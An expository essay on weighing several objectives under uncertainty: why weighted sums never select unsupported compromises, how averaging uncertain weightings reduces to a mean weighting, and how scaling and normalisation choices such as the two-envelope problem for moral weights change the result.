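# Uncertainty about how to weigh several objectives, and whether it reduces to one linear weighting

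## Objectives, weights and compromises that no weights select

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices that serve several aims at once, where doing better on one aim usually means doing worse on another. A food-delivery company wants its deliveries to be cheap, fast and reliable, but the cheapest way to assign couriers is rarely the fastest. The same mathematics applies whether the agent choosing is a person, a firm, a government or a machine such as a care robot.

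An option enters the theory as an *objective vector*, a list of scores with one entry for each objective. Higher scores are better here. (Much of the engineering literature minimises costs instead, which flips the signs.) The simplest way to choose is to turn each list into a single number: give every objective a non-negative weight, multiply each score by its weight, and add. With two objectives and scores $x$ and $y$, the total is

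$$w\,x + (1-w)\,y,$$

where $w$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first objective. A *weighting* is the whole set of weights, here $w$ and $1-w$. Making the weights sum to one loses nothing, as Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, notes: doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the ranking alone. That holds as long as only one weighting is in play.

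The weighted sum is the most widely used method of its kind, according to Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2019) in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*. It leaves the set of options unchanged and often produces an ordinary one-objective problem that existing software can solve. But the software needs exact weights, while people describe their preferences in everyday terms, as Ceyhan (2026) observes in *ParetoChat*, which describes a language-model interface for such problems built at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Even someone willing to name a number may not know what it implies, because the units and scales of the objectives also affect which option ranks first. People who know their options well are therefore often unsure of the weights.

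### A compromise that never wins

Some comparisons need no weights. If one option scores at least as well as another on every objective and better on at least one, it *dominates* the other. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available option dominates it.

Suppose there are three options, scored on two objectives: A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal. A beats C on the first objective but scores zero on the second, and B does the reverse. Someone who cares about both objectives might well want C.

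No weighting gives C the highest total. A's total is $10w$, B's is $10(1-w)$, and C's is $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$. The totals of A and B add up to 10, so the better of the two is always at least 5, and C trails it by at least one point.

A Pareto-optimal option is *supported* if it has the highest total under at least one weighting, and *unsupported* if, like C, it has the highest total under none. The literature has several definitions, which treat zero weights differently. Bazgan and colleagues allow only strictly positive weights, which guarantees that every winner is Pareto-optimal. Bachtler allows zeros, so a dominated option can tie for first place. For example, at $w = 1$ an option (10, -3) would score the same as A. Bachtler, Fritz and Ruzika (2026) point out in *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* that the definitions agree on which options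 are supported when the menu is finite and there are two objectives.

The result is visible on a graph with the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weighting fixes the line's tilt. If the line starts far out at the top right and slides towards the origin without changing its tilt, the first option it touches is the winner. The segment from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies on the origin's side of it, so the line meets A or B before C whatever its tilt.

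The outcome changes if D (6, 6), which lies beyond the segment, replaces C. D's total is 6 for every $w$. It beats A when $10w$ is below 6 and beats B when $10(1-w)$ is below 6, so D wins when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, with ties at both ends.

| Option | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.3$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.7$ | $w = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B (0, 10) | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
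| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

C fails because moving to it from either A or B loses more points than it gains, not because it is balanced, since D is equally balanced. Moving from A to C loses six points on the first objective and gains four on the second, which is an improvement only if $w$ is below 0.4. Moving from B to C gains four on the first and loses six on the second, which is an improvement only if $w$ is above 0.6. No single weighting meets both conditions. Moving to D from either A or B loses four points and gains six, and both moves are improvements if $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

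An option at (5, 5) would be best only at $w = 0.5$, where it would tie with both A and B. Bachtler and colleagues use the general rule that, with two objectives, an option is best under more than one weighting exactly when it is a corner of the outer boundary formed by straight lines around the options. D is a corner, an option at (5, 5) would lie on an edge, and C lies inside.

One objection to the verdict on C relies on an option that this menu does not contain, a coin toss between A and B. The toss would give (5, 5) on average, which would make C look poor.

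The other is to question the scores. Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018), in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*, warn that the trade-off a weighted sum makes depends on the scale of each objective. But changing the units is not enough to make C win under any weighting. If the first objective is recorded in units a tenth the size, A becomes (100, 0) and C becomes (40, 4), which is still on the origin's side of the line from A to B. A nonlinear change of scale can make C win. If we take the square root of every score, A and B become roughly (3.16, 0) and (0, 3.16) while C becomes (2, 2), so at equal weights C wins by 2 to 1.58. A person who insists on C may therefore think that the tenth point on an objective is worth less than the first, which is a reason to write down different objective vectors. The result about C applies once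 the scores reflect what each extra point is worth.

Other methods can select C. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Zheng, 2024) describes a standard one that maximises one objective while keeping the other at or above a minimum. If the minimum on the second objective is 3, A is ruled out, and C beats B on the first objective by 4 to 0. The failure to select C is therefore a limitation of the weighted sum, and an agent who wants C has to choose by some other rule.

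### How much the weighted sum misses

Later work cites Das and Dennis (1997), *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, for the geometrical argument behind this warning, although they already called the fact itself "well-known". They showed that weighted sums reach every part of a continuous curve of Pareto-optimal points only if the curve is convex. When scores are to be maximised, this means that the curve bulges away from the origin. Where it sags inward, no weights select the points in the sag, just as none select C.

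They also examined a second problem, that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced options even on a curve of the right shape. The weights set a slope, and the winning option is the point where the curve has that slope. The menu of A, B and D shows a cruder version of this problem. Moving $w$ from 0.41 to 0.59 leaves the choice at (6, 6), but moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 switches the choice to (10, 0). An error in the weights therefore matters more at some values of $w$ than at others.

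*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates a theorem that every Pareto-optimal option wins under some weighting if, for any two achievable objective vectors, each point on the straight line between them is matched or bettered by some achievable vector. The basic menu fails this condition because nothing on it matches or betters (5, 5). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the menu of A, B and D also fails it even though all three options are supported. According to the paper, the condition fails in many applications, including the paper's own subject, deciding where in a structure to put material.

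When the options are discrete, the gaps can be large. Zheng studied problems in which each option is a string of $n$ zeros and ones. The first objective counts the ones. The second counts ones in the first $n-k$ places and zeros in the last $k$, so the objectives conflict only in the last $k$ places. There are $k+1$ Pareto-optimal objective vectors. Zheng proved that, for $k$ above 2, no set of weightings, even an infinite one, returns more than three of them.

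Setting both $n$ and $k$ to 10 shows why. The Pareto-optimal vectors are then (10, 0), (9, 1) and so on to (0, 10), eleven points all on the segment from A to B. Any $w$ above one half returns (10, 0), and any $w$ below it returns (0, 10). At one half all eleven tie, and the solver returns one of them. All eleven points are therefore supported, and the theorem relies on counting one returned option per weighting. Zheng concedes that restarting many times at one half might find the others. This failure is weaker than C's, which restarting could not fix.

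The two-objective spanning-tree problem is a worse case. The task is to connect all the points of a network with as few links as possible, where each link has two costs. Bachtler and colleagues show that in a network with $m$ links, the number of corner points grows no faster than $m^2$, while the number of Pareto-optimal points can grow exponentially. When it does, almost every Pareto-optimal point is one that no weighting singles out, though many may still tie for first place. The number of unsupported points, which cannot even tie, may also grow exponentially with the size of a discrete problem, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025).

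Counting missed options could exaggerate the loss, since a missed option may have a close neighbour that some weighting does find. This is a good objection when the objectives are to be minimised. Bachtler and colleagues cite a guarantee for two such objectives: for every Pareto-optimal point, there is a corner point that is at least as good on one objective and at most twice as large on the other.

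The guarantee does not hold for scores to be maximised. Bazgan and colleagues trace the difference to compensation. When all costs are positive, a low total rules out a huge cost on any one objective, but a high total score can include almost nothing on one objective if the other is high enough. Their construction resembles the basic menu. With one choice of numbers, it contains (1000, 0.5), (0.5, 1000) and a balanced option at (500, 500). Equal weights favour the balanced option most, yet it still loses by 500 to 500.25. The agent gains a quarter of a point in the weighted total but gets only a thousandth of the balanced option's score on one objective.

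Practical evidence is weaker. Kaushik and colleagues had a simulated robot arm learn two tasks while pursuing three objectives: reward, novel movements, and staying where its learned model of its own motion was reliable. They compared a search over all Pareto-optimal trade-offs with a fixed weighting (0.4 on novelty, 0.3 on each of the others) and with weightings drawn at random for each attempt. When the arm had to reach a goal by way of a checkpoint, the fixed weighting never succeeded, but the random weightings did about as well as the Pareto search. In the drawer-opening task, the Pareto search beat both. They tried only one fixed weighting and acknowledge that another might have done better. The success of random weightings on the first task suggests that the fixed one was a poor choice there, so the experiment is weak evidence that the arm needed unsupported options.

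### Unsure of what, exactly?

The robot arm also illustrates the difference between uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about weights. Its learned model included an estimate of how reliable its predictions of the arm's motion were. Under *uncertainty about outcomes*, the agent does not know which objective vector an option will produce, as when an option yields (8, 8) or (0, 0) with equal chance. Learning more about the world would resolve this uncertainty. The weights were fixed by the researchers, and the arm's uncertainty did not extend to them.

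*Uncertainty about weights* does not affect the vectors. The agent is certain that A delivers (10, 0) but does not know how much that is worth. Suppose it gives equal probability to two weightings, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A's total is 9 under the first and 1 under the second, B's is 1 and then 9, and C's is 4 under both. Learning more about what A does would not help, because the agent is unsure how much each objective should count.

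*Disagreement between people* can produce the same figures. Suppose one person is sure of (0.9, 0.1), another is equally sure of (0.1, 0.9), and they have to choose together. The halves that represented the agent's degrees of belief would now have to represent something else, such as each person's share of influence over the decision. Considerations like fairness and bargaining, which have no obvious place inside a single mind, also become relevant. An argument that works for one of these cases needs a further premise before it applies to another.

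In the second case, C looks like a sensible hedge. An agent unsure between those two weightings risks a total of 1 with either A or B, but is sure of 4 with C. Yet if the right way to handle the uncertainty is to reduce the candidate weightings to a single one, the agent can never choose C, because no single weighting ranks it first. Does uncertainty about how to weigh several objectives reduce to one linear weighting, or can it give an agent good reason to choose a compromise like C?

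## Why averaging over uncertain weights gives a single linear weighting

The most common advice for choosing under uncertainty is to pick the act with the highest *expected utility*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines this as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An agent unsure how much each objective should count can apply this advice by working out each option's total under every candidate weighting, then averaging those totals by the probability of each weighting.

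The agent that gives equal probability to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) therefore values A and B at 5 each and C at 4. It would get the same values by first averaging the two weightings to get (0.5, 0.5) and then scoring each option once.

This shortcut always works. Write $\mathbf{f}(x)$ for the objective vector of an option $x$, a bold $\mathbf{w}$ for a whole weighting, and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x)$ for the weighted total. If the candidates are $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_n$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the expected total is

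$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x)] = p_1\,\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{f}(x) + \dots + p_n\,\mathbf{w}_n\cdot\mathbf{f}(x)$$

$$= (p_1\mathbf{w}_1 + \dots + p_n\mathbf{w}_n)\cdot\mathbf{f}(x) = \bar{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x).$$

The second line only factors out $\mathbf{f}(x)$, leaving the *mean weighting* $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ in the brackets. So whatever options are available, the one with the highest expected total also has the highest total under the mean weighting.

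It follows that C can never come first, whatever probabilities we assign to the weightings. The average of several sets of non-negative weights that each sum to one is another such set, so the mean weighting is also a valid weighting, and no valid weighting ranks C first. If one option alone scores highest under the mean weighting, it is therefore supported. It must also be Pareto-optimal, since an option that dominated it would score at least as much.

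The spread of the agent's beliefs also has no effect on how it ranks options. One agent might be certain of (0.5, 0.5), a second might split its belief equally between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and a third might think every value of $w$, the weight on the first objective, from 0 to 1 is equally likely. All three have the same mean weighting, so they rank the options in every menu the same way. They do this even though the first is certain that A is worth 5, the second thinks it is worth either 9 or 1, and the third thinks it could be worth anything from 0 to 10.

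Decision analysts do something similar when a person can rank the objectives but cannot give them numerical weights. They replace the unknown weights with the *centroid*, the average of all the weightings that fit the ranking. If there are two objectives and the first is more important, its weight $w$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the centroid is (0.75, 0.25). *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compared three formulas for turning a ranking into weights and found the centroid the most accurate. If every weighting that fits the ranking is equally likely, the centroid is the mean weighting, which is the only feature of the uncertain weights that affects the expected total.

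The result also holds for agents that act over many steps. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves that when an agent does not know which reward function is correct, the expected sum of rewards for any policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is the same as it would be under the average reward function. The proof, adapted from a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, swaps the order of two averages, one over reward functions and one over possible courses of events. This is valid because the sums of rewards are bounded.

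That proof doesn't require the candidate reward functions to be weighted sums of objectives. Averaging reduces uncertainty over functions of any form to a single function, but showing that this function is linear in the objectives takes a further premise, such as that every candidate is linear in them.

### What the derivation assumes

The further premise is that every candidate is linear in the objectives. The agent may be unsure of the weights, but it is sure that it should multiply each score by a fixed number and add the results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this a common assumption and gives a practical reason for it. Weighting the total rewards gives the same result as weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up, so a problem with a vector of rewards at each step becomes an ordinary one with a single reward. This makes linear candidates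 easy to compute with, but it isn't evidence that anyone's values are linear.

A second premise is that all the candidate weightings share a scale, so that a point under one is worth the same as a point under another. One way to set a common scale is to require each candidate's weights to sum to one. There are other ways, and the computer scientist Craig Boutilier warns that decisions based on averaging over uncertain utility functions are sensitive to how those functions are represented.

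The weights must also be independent of the outcomes. This holds for A, B and C because their objective vectors are certain. If the vectors are uncertain too, the agent can replace both the weighting and the vector with their averages only if the two do not vary together. *Supervised Reward Inference* assumes this by treating the reward function and the course of events as separate random draws.

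Finally, the agent must maximise the expected total, so it values an option equally likely to be worth 9 or 1 the same as one worth 5 for sure. An agent that chooses for the worst case, or that dislikes uncertainty about the total, does not satisfy this premise.

The conclusion follows from the four premises by simple algebra, so anyone who thinks that uncertainty about the weights can justify C has to reject at least one of the premises.

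### The compromises that averaging does select

The result doesn't require the agent to back one of its candidate weightings. Suppose the agent is sure that only one objective matters but has no idea which, so it gives equal probability to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose D (6, 6) is available.

| Option | Total under (1, 0) | Total under (0, 1) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
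| B (0, 10) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

D wins although neither candidate ranks it first. The probabilities need not be equal. The probability of (1, 0) is also the mean weight on the first objective, so D wins whenever that probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, the same range as before. Uncertainty about the weights therefore does produce compromise, but only a supported one. C also comes between A and B under both candidates, but it is not supported and still finishes last.

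The agent that picks D is certain that it is not picking the best option. A well-known example in ethics, which the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, has the same feature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a doctor can treat a skin illness with one of three drugs. The first would relieve the condition without curing it. One of the other two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. It seems that the doctor ought to prescribe the first drug, knowing that another would do better.

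Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, returns to the example to criticise a theory that ties the right act to what the agent would want if fully informed. The mild drug is the one drug that a fully informed doctor would certainly not want to give. Likewise, the agent that picks D would want A or B if it learned which objective matters.

The mild drug is the best choice because it has the highest expected value. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, reports values that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman assigned to a version of the case: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one and -100 for death. Each risky drug has an expected value of -25, compared with 40 for the mild drug. Smith traces the structure of the case to a 1980 book by Donald Regan.

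Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives a version whose numbers almost match the menu here. Miners are trapped by rising floodwater and are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the first gate saves ten if they are in the first shaft and nobody if they are in the second. Closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Parfit concludes that we ought to close the third gate, even though we know that one of the others would save an extra life. With one score for each shaft, the three gates are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (9, 9), so the third gate is like D but with higher scores.

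If the third gate would save only four, its score is (4, 4), the same as C's. Parfit's rule is to do whatever has the greatest expected goodness, which rules out the third gate because each of the other two saves five on average. Different beliefs about where the miners are would not make the third gate the best choice, because they would raise the expected number saved by one of the other two above five. The mild drug is the wrong choice for a doctor who knows everything, but the right one for a doctor who cannot tell the other two drugs apart. C differs from the mild drug because it is the wrong choice for an agent that maximises the expected total, whatever the agent knows.

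Some people would still rather save four for certain than take an even chance of saving ten or none. That preference is not obviously unreasonable, but it departs from ranking options by plain expected value, so Jackson's case does not support it.

Even the support for D assumes that an agent should treat uncertainty about what matters like uncertainty about what its actions will do. The arithmetic is the same for both, but Jackson's doctor is unsure what the drugs will do, while the agent choosing between A, B and D is unsure what matters. According to Smith, Zimmerman lets uncertainty about values affect what a person ought to do, but most others who tie obligation to expected value have not adopted this position.

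### When one of the candidates is not linear

The argument relies more than it seems to on the premise that every candidate is linear. Suppose the agent gives half its credence to equal weights and half to a rule that rates an option by the smaller of its two scores. Under equal weights, A gets 5 and C gets 4. Under the smaller-score rule, A gets 0 and C gets 4. The averages are 2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 4 for C.

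C now has the highest expected score, so choosing it requires no special attitude to risk. This holds whenever the credence $p$ in the smaller-score rule is above 0.2, because A and B each average $5(1-p)$, which is then below C's 4.

Averaging still produces a single function, which in this case multiplies an option's smaller score by 0.75 and its larger score by 0.25 and adds the results. This function is not a weighting, because a weighting assigns its numbers to particular objectives, whereas here the 0.75 goes to whichever objective has the lower score. As before, averaging removes the uncertainty, but the rule against unsupported options no longer holds.

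How much this matters depends on whether such candidates deserve any credence. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020) notes that non-linear and even discontinuous utility functions can arise when an agent needs to reach a minimum on one of the objectives. For example, a rule that gives zero to any option scoring below 3 on either objective, and otherwise applies equal weights, would help C just as much as the smaller-score rule does. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) assumes only that people prefer more of each objective, other things being equal. The averaged function above meets that condition, since raising either score raises the result, so someone who knows only that more is better has no grounds for ruling it out.

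The objectives themselves sometimes show whether the smaller-score rule applies. The rule nearly fits food and water on an expedition, because the expedition has to end when either runs out, but it doesn't fit the cost and speed of a food delivery, because a cheap delivery is worth something even if it is slow.

Rescaling each objective separately, as with the square roots earlier, can let a linear weighting capture diminishing returns. It cannot capture the smaller-score rule, because under that rule the value of a point on one objective depends on the score on the other. An extra point on the first objective is worth nothing to A (10, 0) but a full point to an option at (3, 10). The linearity premise therefore requires that, once each objective has a suitable scale, a point on it is worth the same whatever the option scores on the other objectives.

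Counting the smaller of the two scores as a third objective also restores linearity. The scores become (10, 0, 0) for A, (0, 10, 0) for B and (4, 4, 4) for C. C then wins if most of the weight is on the third objective. The theorem still holds, but it is much less informative, because any function could be made an objective in the same way. The claim that uncertainty reduces to one linear weighting therefore has content only if the list of objectives is fixed beforehand.

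Non-linear candidates also complicate choices with uncertain outcomes. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes between applying a utility function to the average outcome, to each whole course of events, and to each individual reward. These give the same result if the function is linear but can recommend different policies if it is not. For example, an option might yield (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance. The smaller-score rule rates the average outcome, (5, 5), at 5, but rates both possible outcomes at 0. Equal weights give 5 either way. An agent therefore has to decide which calculation it cares about only if at least one of its candidates is non-linear.

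### Is it a mistake to choose C?

If the right function is certain to be linear, some other option is better than C whatever the true weights are. By itself, this is a weak argument for averaging. When (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the only candidate weightings, some other option was better than D under each of them, but D was still a sensible choice.

The defender has a better argument from a theorem in economics. In *Dominance and Optimality*, Cheng and Börgers (2023) consider an agent with finitely many actions whose payoffs depend on the situation. They prove that, under certain conditions, if an action is not best in any situation, some fixed average of the other actions beats it in every situation. Weightings satisfy these conditions when each situation is a weighting. The main condition is that payoffs are linear in the situation, and an option's total is linear in the weights.

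The theorem is easy to check for C. A leads C by $10w - 4$ and B leads C by $6 - 10w$, so an equal average of A and B beats C by one point under every weighting. A leads D by $10w - 6$ and B leads D by $4 - 10w$. Both leads are negative at $w = 0.5$, so no average of A and B can beat D everywhere. In general, Cheng and Börgers plot the rivals' leads in every situation as a set of points. If the set never touches the region where no lead is positive, a flat boundary separates the two, and its tilt gives the proportions of the winning average.

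So C and D differ in more than their average totals, and the defender can say exactly how. But the average of A and B is not an available option, and neither A nor B beats C under every weighting. A critic who has no view about the weights can tell the person who chose C that a better option was available, but not which one. Cheng and Börgers stress that their results hold only if averages of several actions count as rivals. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* likewise distinguishes two questions when the weights are only partly known: whether the available information implies that one option is better than another, and whether any weights that fit the information make an option best. If the agent knows nothing about the weights, no option is provably better than C, yet C is not best under any weighting.

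Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the agent has probabilities for the weightings. If it does, and it ranks options by their expected value, the critic can name an option better than C. That option is A when the mean weight on the first objective is above one half, B when it is below, and either one when it is exactly one half. C still beats A under some weightings, but that doesn't justify choosing C when another option has a higher expected value.

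If the agent has no probabilities, the reply is harder to dismiss. Smith describes a doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can do nothing or try one of two treatments, and he has no idea how likely the outcomes are. A reliable colleague has told him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. The worst outcome of doing nothing has a value of -30, compared with -110 and -160 for the treatments. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious doctor would do nothing, even though Harry knows that another option has a higher expected value. An agent with no probabilities for the weightings faces much the same choice with C. It knows that A or B has a higher expected total than C, but not which, and the wrong one could be worth nothing.

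Smith criticizes Zimmerman for using Jackson's case to argue that we ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. Smith replies that the same reasoning, applied to Harry, would show that we ought to do whatever has the least bad worst outcome, which Smith calls a "wild conclusion". Smith accepts, though, that judging options by their worst outcomes may be the best advice for someone who knows as little as Harry. That leaves room for C, but only where the agent knows too little about the weights to work out a mean weighting.

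## Which weighting counts as the average

The weightings (4, 1) and (8, 2) rank every menu in the same way, because only the ratio between the numbers affects the ranking. In an average of candidate weightings, the size of the numbers also matters, because a candidate with larger numbers counts for more. The derivation therefore needed the premise that all the candidates share a scale.

Suppose an agent thinks two weightings are equally likely. Under 4-to-1, a point on the first objective is worth four points on the second, and under 1-to-4 the reverse is true. To average them, the agent has to write each as a pair of numbers, and there are at least three natural ways to do that.

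| Convention | 4-to-1 | 1-to-4 | Mean weighting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second weight is one | (4, 1) | (0.25, 1) | (2.125, 1) | 21.25 | 10 | 12.5 |
| First weight is one | (1, 0.25) | (1, 4) | (1, 2.125) | 10 | 21.25 | 12.5 |
| Weights sum to one | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The agent's beliefs are the same in every row, yet A wins in one, B wins in another, and they tie in the last. C loses each time, as it must under any mean weighting. If we add option D (6, 6), it wins when the weights sum to one, but under each of the other two conventions it scores 18.75 and loses to A or B, which scores 21.25.

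Rescaling a candidate has the same effect as changing its probability. If we multiply each candidate $\mathbf{w}_i$ by a positive number $\lambda_i$, the average becomes

$$p_1\lambda_1\mathbf{w}_1 + \dots + p_n\lambda_n\mathbf{w}_n,$$

which ranks options exactly as the original candidates would with probabilities proportional to $p_i\lambda_i$. When the second weight is one, the weights in 4-to-1 add up to 5 and those in 1-to-4 add up to 1.25. The agent therefore chooses as if it had kept the weights summing to one and given 4-to-1 a probability of 0.8. An onlooker who sees only its choices cannot tell whether it thinks 4-to-1 is more likely or thinks that more is at stake if 4-to-1 is right.

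Making the weights sum to one assumes that one point on each objective, taken together, is worth the same under both candidates. That assumption depends on the units. Suppose we record the first objective in units a tenth the size, so that A becomes (100, 0), and divide the first weight by ten to match. Neither candidate's ranking changes. But if we then rescale each candidate's weights to sum to one again, the mean weighting is about (0.155, 0.845), and A beats B by 15.5 to 8.4.

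The same issue comes up when the weightings belong to different people. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, estimated how 26 people weigh six aims of the US heart transplant system, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. They averaged the results into one weighting and used it to design an allocation policy. They note that averaging requires a common scale, and they work with two, one where each person's weights sum to one and one where the squares of the weights do. On the first scale, a specialist who cares about only one aim and a generalist who cares equally about all six have the same influence on the average. On the second, the generalist has more influence, because the generalist's six weights are about 0.41 each and add up to 2.45, while the specialist's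 still add up to 1.

### When averaging makes sense

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examined the problem for utility functions in general. An option's "expected expected utility" is its expected utility averaged over the candidate functions. Preferences do not settle a utility function's numbers. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every value, leaves preferences unchanged, both between options and between lotteries (random choices between options with stated probabilities). Adding a constant does not affect how options compare in the average, because it changes every option's average equally, but multiplying changes how much the candidate counts.

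Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, restate the two conditions that Boutilier proved sufficient for sensible averaging. The first is continuity, which means that if an option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as that option. The second is *extremum equivalence*, which means that every candidate has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and that the value of each is also the same across candidates.

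The basic menu fails this condition, because A is the best option under 4-to-1 and the worst under 1-to-4. But the agent can add two imaginary outcomes, (10, 10) and (0, 0), which are better and worse than everything on the menu under both candidates. Suppose the agent values these at 10 and 0 whichever candidate is right. Then A is worth 8 under 4-to-1, the same as an 80% chance of (10, 10) and a 20% chance of (0, 0). Under 1-to-4, A is worth 2, the same as a 20% chance of (10, 10) and an 80% chance of (0, 0). Since the candidates are equally likely, the agent can treat A as a 50% chance of (10, 10). C is as good as a 40% chance under both. This turns uncertainty about values into ordinary uncertainty about which of two fixed prizes the agent will get, so the usual case for averaging applies.

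Using these end points is equivalent to making the weights sum to one, and other end points give different answers. If the agent takes (20, 10) as the best outcome and values it at 100 under both candidates, B beats A by 38.9 to 30.6, even though the available options are the same.

Setting the same end points for every candidate weighting also assumes that they matter equally under each one, which may not hold. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), on medical decisions, describes the usual practice of giving the best possible outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, but concedes that the worst outcome is not necessarily equally bad for everyone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found a similar problem in ranking text-generating systems by averaging people's ratings. For translation, they argue, one could fix the ends of the scale by showing every rater a correct and an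 incorrect version. Good stories are too varied for that, and giving everyone the same scale from 0 to 100 does not make a point mean the same to each rater.

An agent could try to set the scale without shared end points by comparing combinations of an option and a weighting. It might ask whether getting A if 4-to-1 is right would be better than getting B if 1-to-4 is right. If it judges them equally good, that sets the scale, and A and B tie. But the agent never faces this choice, because it cannot choose which weighting is right. Its real choices cannot set the scale either, because they depend only on each candidate weighting's probability multiplied by its size. The scale has to come from a judgement about how much is at stake, and some people may find that they have no such judgement.

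### People, chickens and two envelopes

The same difficulty arises in comparing the welfare of different species. Suppose a charity can spare either one person or ten chickens the same painful injury. It thinks a chicken's suffering is equally likely to matter as much as a person's or a hundredth as much. If it measures in human units, a chicken is worth 0.505 people on average, so ten chickens are worth about five people and the charity should help the chickens. If it measures in chicken units, a person is worth either 1 or 100 chickens, or 50.5 on average, so the charity should help the person.

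This is the *two-envelope problem* for moral weights, which represent how much each creature's welfare counts. The name comes from a puzzle about money that has prompted at least 150 papers in about 35 years, according to *Rationality applied* (Hoffmann, 2022). One of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other. Someone picks one and reasons that the other is equally likely to contain half or twice as much. That averages 1.25 times as much, so they conclude that they should swap. After swapping, they can use the same reasoning to conclude that they should swap back.

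A common diagnosis is that "the amount in my envelope" is not a fixed unit. The error disappears once everything is measured in dollars. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping is equally likely to gain or lose $10, so there is no reason to swap. Whether the charity can avoid the error in a similar way depends on whether there is a fixed unit for moral weights.

One proposal is to hold the value of human welfare fixed and let that of other animals vary. *Welfare and moral weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this because the kinds of welfare we value directly are human ones. The essay adds that this would raise the priority of nonhuman animals. In the charity's figures, averaging in human units makes a chicken worth 0.505 of a person, while averaging in chicken units and converting back makes it worth only about 0.02. Human units never give the lower figure,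 because the average of a set of positive ratios is always at least as large as the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals.

Holding human welfare fixed is reasonable if the charity knows how much human suffering matters and is unsure only how a chicken's compares. It is harder to defend if the charity is torn between theories of what makes suffering bad, because human suffering might matter more under one theory than another.

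The source of the uncertainty therefore matters. If the charity accepts a single moral theory and is unsure only about the facts, such as how intensely chickens feel pain, the theory supplies the unit for the weights. In the running example, suppose the agent cares only about saving lives, but does not know whether a point on the first objective saves four lives and a point on the second saves one, or the reverse. The weights are then in lives, their mean is (2.5, 2.5), and A and B tie. If the two possibilities were instead (4, 1) and (0.25, 1) lives, A would win. Neither result is arbitrary, because the facts determine the sizes of the weights.

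The writer Brian Tomasik thinks the puzzle about money can be solved but the moral one cannot, at least when the weights come from rival theories. In his view, a theory's numbers represent only the trade-offs that the theory endorses, and there is no common unit for adding them to another theory's numbers. If so, the charity has to either use a rule that never compares sizes across theories or stipulate a scale and defend it on other grounds.

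### Giving every candidate an equal say

One such ground might be fairness between the candidates, which would mean scaling them so that the available options are equally spread out under each. *Normalising by range* makes the gap between the best and worst options the same under every candidate. *Normalising by variance* equalises the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, so it takes account of every option, not only the best and worst.

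Another method, which *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-mean normalisation, equalises the gap between the best option and the average one. The average is what an agent could expect from choosing at random. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* says the method is appealing because it gives each candidate an equal chance to move the outcome away from what a random choice would give. The post also acknowledges that "random" is not well defined.

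With 4-to-1 and 1-to-4 equally likely, all of these methods produce a tie between A and B on the basic menu. Adding options that should make no difference can easily break the tie.

| Menu | Range | Variance | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | tie | tie | tie |
| A, B, C and (0, 5) | B | B | B |
| A, B, C and a copy of B | tie | A | B |

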